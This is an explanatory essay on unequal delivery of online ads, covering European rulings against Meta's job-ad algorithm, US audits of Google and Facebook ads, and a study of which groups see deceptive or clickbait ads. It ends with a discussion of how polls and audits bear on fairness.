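In Europe, regulators have treated unequal delivery as discrimination. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and advertised them on Facebook. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group that brought a complaint together with Global Witness, told Anadolu Ajansı that ads for electricians and mechanics went mainly to men and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women.

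On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta over how it showed job ads. According to CNN's Dotto, the institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains that showing job ads counts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and that the tests by Global Witness were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. The case therefore did not need a woman who had noticed that she wasn't shown a job ad.

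The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025. It gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling.

In the newest American audit, *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that used Google ads to promote advice and grants for small businesses. The agency wanted men and women to see its ads equally often, but between April and November 2024 the ads went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male. Part of the difference may be due to who searches for business advice, since these ads appeared beside search results.

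Corpus and Koenecke reduced the skew by dividing the budget between groups, as Imana and colleagues had. They also set aside money for people whose gender Google could not infer. These people may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, and campaigns aimed only at "male" and "female" users would have missed them.

Removing sensitive targeting options has not stopped ad delivery from following personal traits either. In 2022, Meta removed options based on health causes, religion, sexual orientation and political beliefs. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) found in *When Ads Become Profiles* that the ads shown to 891 Australian Facebook users still correlated with private traits. From the ads alone, a language model could infer users' education, employment status and preferred party more accurately than estimates based on census data. A stranger with a copy of Nadia's ads might therefore learn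 a good deal about her, but she still could not tell from them what her neighbours were seeing.

### Opinions about ads people really received

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) recorded the ads people saw on Facebook and asked the same people what they thought of them. The researchers recruited 184 American users through Prolific and Facebook ads, and analysed data from the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads. Of these, 82 were white, 32 Black, 16 Hispanic and 16 Asian, with some people in more than one group, and 44 were Generation X or older. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022.

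A browser extension recorded 88,509 different ads in participants' desktop news feeds. The researchers and two trained students classified 32,587 randomly selected ads. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the advertised page and read reviews of the company. Each month, participants said what they liked or disliked about up to 35 of the ads they had been shown.

| Kind of ad | Example | Disliked |
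|---|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited by Facebook | Unsafe dietary supplements | 50% |
| Deceptive | Guaranteed monthly income | 49% |
| Clickbait | "Click to find out" | 49% |
| Sensitive | Loans, weight loss, gambling | 44% |
| Opportunity | Jobs, housing, degrees | 32% |
| Healthcare | Gym equipment | 31% |
| Neutral | Everyday products | 29% |

Participants disliked the top four kinds of ad significantly more than neutral ads, so the researchers called those four *problematic*. This label depends on both the researchers' classification and the participants' opinions. The label is rough because participants did not dislike about half of the ads it covers.

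On average, 12% of the ads participants saw were problematic, but some people saw far more. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the views of deceptive ads. To separate the platform's role from the advertisers', the researchers repeated their analysis using only ads that every American adult was eligible to see. The table gives differences in percentage points, with traits such as age, gender and education held constant.

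| Comparison | All ads | Ads open to every adult |
|---|---|---|
| Older people: problematic ads | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Women: problematic ads | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Black people: clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Hispanic people: deceptive ads | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

The age gap appeared even among ads that advertisers had left open to everyone. Among younger white men without a degree, the comparison group, problematic ads made up 12% of all ads and 19% of those open to everyone. Both shares were about two-fifths higher for older people. Advertisers also contributed to the gap through targeting. Nearly half of all the ads used age targeting, and advertisers included older people in the audience for deceptive and clickbait ads more often than for neutral ads.

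The researchers could not determine how much of the skew came from advertisers' choices and how much from the delivery software, because only 22% of problematic ads were open to every adult and they did not know the advertisers' budgets. The software also responds to what people do, so if older users click on more clickbait, it will probably show them more of it.

The results for race are weaker. Ali and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them, but the two estimates are almost the same (1.3 and 1.1 points). The second is less certain, so it doesn't rule out a role for delivery. The result for Hispanic people comes from 16 participants and is one of 36 comparisons in the same analysis, so it needs repeating.

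Women saw fewer problematic ads mainly because they saw fewer financial ads. These included ads for savings accounts as well as expensive loans, so seeing fewer of them may have protected some women from bad offers but kept others from seeing good ones.

The study combined people's opinions of ads with records of who received them, and found that some groups receive more of the ads people dislike. Neither a poll nor an audit alone would have shown this. A 60-year-old participant could recognise a scam on her screen, but she could not know that younger people were seeing fewer. The survey did not include this information, and none of the reasons it listed for disliking an ad concerned who else had seen it. The study therefore leaves open whether participants would have called the difference unfair.

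### Fair rules with unequal results

Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations describe how the advertiser chose its audience. For an ad open to all adults in the country, an accurate explanation could mention only age and location, and leave out the software's prediction that men were more likely to click. According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad, but few users will ever hear this.

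In the seltzer experiment by Shaddy and colleagues, people who read that they had seen the ad as members of the general public rated this as fair on average. The lumber ads in the 2019 audit could have carried a similar explanation, because the researchers had not selected by gender, yet their audience was 90% male. Participants presumably took "general public" to mean that the ad reached everyone equally, which is a reasonable reading, but Facebook does not deliver ads that way.

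People rated demographic targeting as less fair than broad advertising, but it can make the audience more equal if the advertiser divides the budget between separate campaigns for men and women. American platforms' rules against demographic targeting would stop an employer from doing this for a job ad.

Plane and colleagues came closer to describing delivery by telling respondents that people of one race saw the job ad "more frequently", but they gave no numbers. Respondents who pictured a small difference may have called it a minor problem, but might have objected to an audience that was 75% Black or 72% white. Many also excused targeting based on browsing, which can act as a proxy for race.

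Advertisers' targeting still affects who can see an ad. In the 2023 panel, the typical ad for a job, home or degree could be shown to 37 million people, compared with 118 million for a neutral ad. People who object to advertisers' choices are therefore objecting to a real restriction, though the platform may skew the audience further.

### What measurement cannot settle

These results are a strong reason not to judge which practices are fair by polls alone. Users who say that their ads treat them fairly are judging from what they see on their screens, which leaves out the most important evidence. Their approval of ads based on interests also doesn't mean that they approve of showing apprenticeship ads mostly to men.

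Auditors can't settle the question by counting viewers either. In 2019 Ali and colleagues found that Facebook showed bodybuilding ads mostly to men and cosmetics ads mostly to women, but they declined to call every such difference wrong. Someone has to decide which differences matter and what an equal audience would be. The state agency tried to match the balance of men and women in the population, while Meta's system is designed to match the balance in the eligible audience. An employer might prefer the balance among people looking for work. An auditor's verdict on the same ad could depend on which balance they used.

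The public can also identify problems that an auditor might leave out. Facebook allows many ads for loans, weight loss and gambling, subject to extra rules. The 2023 researchers would have had less reason to count these ads alongside scams if they had not asked participants.

People can judge results if they see the numbers. *PreferenceNet* (2021) includes a survey in which respondents read what percentages of an ad's audience came from two groups and say whether the split is fair. In one version, they first read a definition of fairness, so it tests whether they can apply that definition. In another, they choose the fairer of two splits, which reveals more about their own views. Unlike the food assistance survey by Koenecke and colleagues, neither version mentions what would be given up for a fairer split.

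Even an informed majority could be wrong about a minority's interests, or not care about them. If most people were content for the apprenticeship ad to go mainly to men, Nadia could still have a claim under equal treatment law. Public opinion is more useful on questions the law leaves open, such as how much more a state agency should pay to reach women who might start a business.
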